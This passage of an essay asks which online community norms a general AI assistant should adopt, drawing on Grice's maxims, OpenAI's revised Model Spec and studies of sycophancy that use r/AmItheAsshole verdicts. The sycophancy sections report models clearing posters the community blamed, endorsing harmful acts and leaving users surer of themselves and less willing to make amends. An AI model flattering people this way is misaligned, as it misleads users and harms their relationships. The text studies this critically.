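The purpose of a request is often clear even when the user names no community. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) argues, using three examples, that the ideals of good conversation depend on what people are trying to achieve. Scientific discussion aims at knowledge, so claims need evidence. Public political discussion aims to let people who disagree cooperate, so civility matters most. Storytelling aims at originality, and whether a statement is true may not matter at all.

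Standards also vary within each domain. A journal article needs citations for most of its claims, a school textbook can simplify, and two scientists choosing their next experiment can trade hunches. Some conversations belong to more than one domain. Political satire, for example, may be uncivil on purpose.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a case for some general norms, which they take from the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice held that people cooperating in a conversation give as much information as its purpose requires and not much more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, stay relevant, and speak clearly. These maxims seem to apply in most domains, but what counts as following them differs from one domain to another.

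The norm "stay on topic" varies in the same way. This variation is less of a problem for an assistant, because the user's question usually shows what is relevant. A model could therefore adopt Grice's maxims by default and use each request to work out what they require. This method will fail when the user's purpose is unclear. If someone describes a quarrel without saying whether they want advice or sympathy, for example, the model can ask which they want.

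### Defaults set in writing

Developers settle many defaults by writing them down. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) reorganises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision adds a default on following relevant social norms and guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. It also drops much of the detailed guidance on style.

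This is closest to the second position, with more left to the model's judgement. A developer still has to decide which norms are relevant. Suppose a user wants help with a post complaining about a subreddit's moderators. The moderators' norm against such posts is relevant because they may remove the post, but that is a reason to warn the user, not to refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary on the changes, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

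Anthropic also uses a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), describes OpenAI's revision as echoing this approach. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, current models do not yet fully follow the new Spec. A written default therefore states only what the developer wants, and training on approval may still lead the model to behave differently.

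Writing defaults down lets outsiders read them and object, which nobody can do with the scores inside a reward model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a similar reason for having the Spec, saying that the company wants AI that more people can understand and help to shape.

### Why a common norm may not be a good one

Even if researchers proved that a norm held in nearly every community, they would need two further steps to conclude that a model should adopt it.

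A common norm may be bad and a rare one good. Leibo and colleagues point out that many societies once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research finding that women are more likely than men to be given necessary but unrewarding tasks, including administrative work. An online example is the norm against criticising moderators, which benefits the people who enforce it. Conversely, hostility to immigrants would not become acceptable just because few communities had a norm against it.

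A norm may also depend on who is speaking and to whom. People may joke about their own father's faults, but a friend who agrees too warmly can cause offence. A comment that only says "thanks" may clutter a public thread for other readers, but a private chat has no other readers. A model that had learned to treat bare thanks as a poor contribution would be applying a rule for public threads to private chats, where the rule serves no purpose.

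Some ordinary courtesies are also questionable when a model performs them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are wary of models that thank, apologise or congratulate, because these acts express a state of mind that a model may not have. They make an exception for a therapy agent that says "I'm sorry to hear that", provided this helps the patient and the nature of the interaction is clear. They are also cautious about promises that a model will not remember or cannot keep.

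Those who favour adopting the most common norms can reply that a norm's popularity is still evidence that it helps strangers talk to each other. Leibo and colleagues suggest that societies have long been under pressure to invent or imitate norms that help people cooperate, which may explain why so many cultures expect people to curb their selfishness. Something similar could happen online if constant insults drive members away, because the communities that survive would mostly be ones that found a way to limit insults.

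A norm can be useful even when nobody knows why. Leibo and colleagues describe how a group might avoid poisonous plants because its members believe the plants are sacred. The belief is wrong, but anyone who dropped the rule for that reason could die. Similarly, a developer who rejects every norm that lacks a convincing justification may discard some that work.

If a norm is common across communities, that is some evidence that it is useful, but the evidence has limits. Copying and platform policy can make a norm common without many communities having tested it. Leibo and colleagues also argue that people punish breaches of pointless rules much as they punish breaches of important ones, so strict enforcement does not show that a norm is useful. And a norm may help a community survive at some members' expense. For example, a ban on criticising moderators might well stop volunteer moderators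 from quitting, but members could no longer object to how they are moderated.

As a reasonable compromise, a general model can follow an unexplained common norm when doing so has little downside, as with greetings, but should require a reason when the norm would silence or disadvantage someone.

### Community verdicts as a standard for advice

Researchers already use one community's judgement as a standard for models. In r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The verdicts are useful for measuring sycophancy because they provide a reference answer, which most personal advice lacks.

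Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, collected 4,000 of these posts. The top comment blamed the poster in half of them and cleared the poster in the other half. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park after finding no bins. The human response was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up commendable. Eight models cleared an average of 42% of the posters the community had blamed.

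The study also reports how often models blamed authors whom the community had cleared. These are the results for three of the models when they had to give a one-word verdict:

| Model | Cleared an author whom the community blamed | Blamed an author whom the community cleared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Scout, asked to be direct even if critical | 8% | 77% |

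Gemini looks the least sycophantic in the first column, but it also blamed nearly half of the people the community thought were in the right. Asking Llama for direct advice mostly made it blame everybody. A test that uses only authors the community blamed would miss this and reward a model for being harsh.

One test in a larger study has the same weakness. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose writers the community had blamed, and found that the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. A model that condemned every writer would have received the best possible score, 0%. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which tracks sycophancy through successive stages of training, also uses 2,000 posts whose writers were blamed.

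But models also agreed too readily in a test that did not use Reddit's opinion as the standard. The 2026 study gave them statements describing harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The verdicts are a doubtful standard. Voters are strangers who have heard one side of the story. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier research found the subreddit unusually ready to clear people, while other critics consider its users too harsh. When the community had blamed a poster, models were more likely to wrongly clear them if they mentioned a husband or boyfriend than if they mentioned a wife or girlfriend. The researchers say this difference exaggerates a trend already present in the verdicts.

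Experiments give a better reason to avoid flattery, because they measure its effects on people. In one, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, so their approval was a poor guide to the quality of the advice.

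Nobody established who was at fault in these conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Still, an adviser that hears only one side and makes people surer of themselves, whatever happened, is giving bad advice. An exploratory analysis in the study's 2025 preprint found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. A model could routinely ask how the other person saw things without learning to give the subreddit's verdicts.

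A general model need not learn the subreddit's bluntness either. In another of the experiments, making the replies warm or machine-like had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. *FIGS* (2026) criticises the 2025 study's scoring method for counting warmth as sycophancy. Replies written to minimise their sycophancy scores passed under that method, but most failed *FIGS*'s own check on whether they validated the user to a suitable degree. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) similarly found that people associate an excited tone, but not an obsequious one, with good qualities in a model. Developers can therefore try to reduce unwarranted agreement while keeping warmth.

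### Ten norms sorted

No published test decides which community norms a general model should adopt. The arguments and evidence so far suggest asking four questions about each one:

1. Is it common across different types of community?
2. Does it still look common after discounting the effects of the platform, such as site-wide policy and the way votes work?
3. Does it fit the role of an assistant, which is not a member of the community and usually talks to one person?
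4. Can someone justify it without appealing to its popularity?

The first two questions test how strongly a norm's prevalence supports adopting it. Scoring replies by agreement across divided groups could improve the evidence from prevalence, but could not answer the third or fourth question. A "no" to the third should normally rule a norm out, however popular it is. A clear "yes" to the fourth can be enough to adopt a rare norm, provided the norm also fits the role.

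| Norm | Common? | Without the platform's influence? | Fits an assistant? | Justified? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid slurs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adopt by default |
| Avoid personal attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adopt by default |
| Avoid hostility to immigrants | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Adopt by default |
| Be brief | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes, if the answer is complete | Adopt by default |
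| Cite sources | No | No | Yes | Yes, for factual claims | Adopt when the setting calls for it |
| Be funny | Yes | Partly | Sometimes | Sometimes | Adopt when the setting calls for it |
| Leave out bare thanks | No | No | Only in public threads | Only in public threads | Adopt when the setting calls for it |
| Share personal anecdotes | In some types | Probably | No | Yes, for people | Do not adopt |
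| Avoid hedging | Doubtful | Unclear | No | No | Do not adopt |
| Do not criticise moderators | Disputed | Unclear | No | No | Do not adopt |

A default can have exceptions. A translator may need to render a slur from a novel, and someone who asks for a roast has invited insults. Reclaimed slurs are different because whether they are acceptable depends on who is speaking. A model doesn't belong to any of the groups that reclaimed them, so it has no standing to use them as members do, but it has no reason to scold members who use them.

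The case for the norm against hostility to immigrants depends almost entirely on the fourth question. Like the norm against racist abuse, it can be justified because it protects people from contempt for belonging to a group. It doesn't cover opinions about policy, so a model that follows it can still set out the case for lower immigration.

A general model should follow Grice's version of brevity, which is to say as much as the purpose requires and not much more. Short comments may win votes partly because more readers finish them, and that is no reason to give an incomplete answer to someone who wants a full one.

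Whether a model should cite sources depends more on the question than on the community. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together needs an answer they can check, even in a support forum where nobody cites anything. The sources must also support the claims, and popular approval does not guarantee that they do.

Personal anecdotes don't suit a model's role, because the model would have to invent a past to tell them. It can report other people's experiences if it makes clear whose they are, and it can speak as a character in a story the user has asked for.

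There is little evidence that communities have a norm against hedging. A model should hedge when it is unsure or the evidence is uncertain, but not merely to avoid displeasing the user. Models also hedge when they don't need to. Cheng and colleagues found indirect language in 87% of models' replies to open-ended requests for advice, compared with 20% of people's.

The norm against personal attacks already covers abuse of moderators, so a separate norm for moderators would only add protection from criticism. A general model should be willing to help a member write a fair complaint. The closest equivalent for the model itself is criticism of its developer, who has the same conflict of interest as a moderator deleting complaints about moderation.

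Several of these decisions are open to dispute, especially those justified by values that not everyone shares. But deciding by prevalence alone would give worse results. The developer would make the model joke with everyone and would have no clear reason to stop it from being hostile to immigrants.
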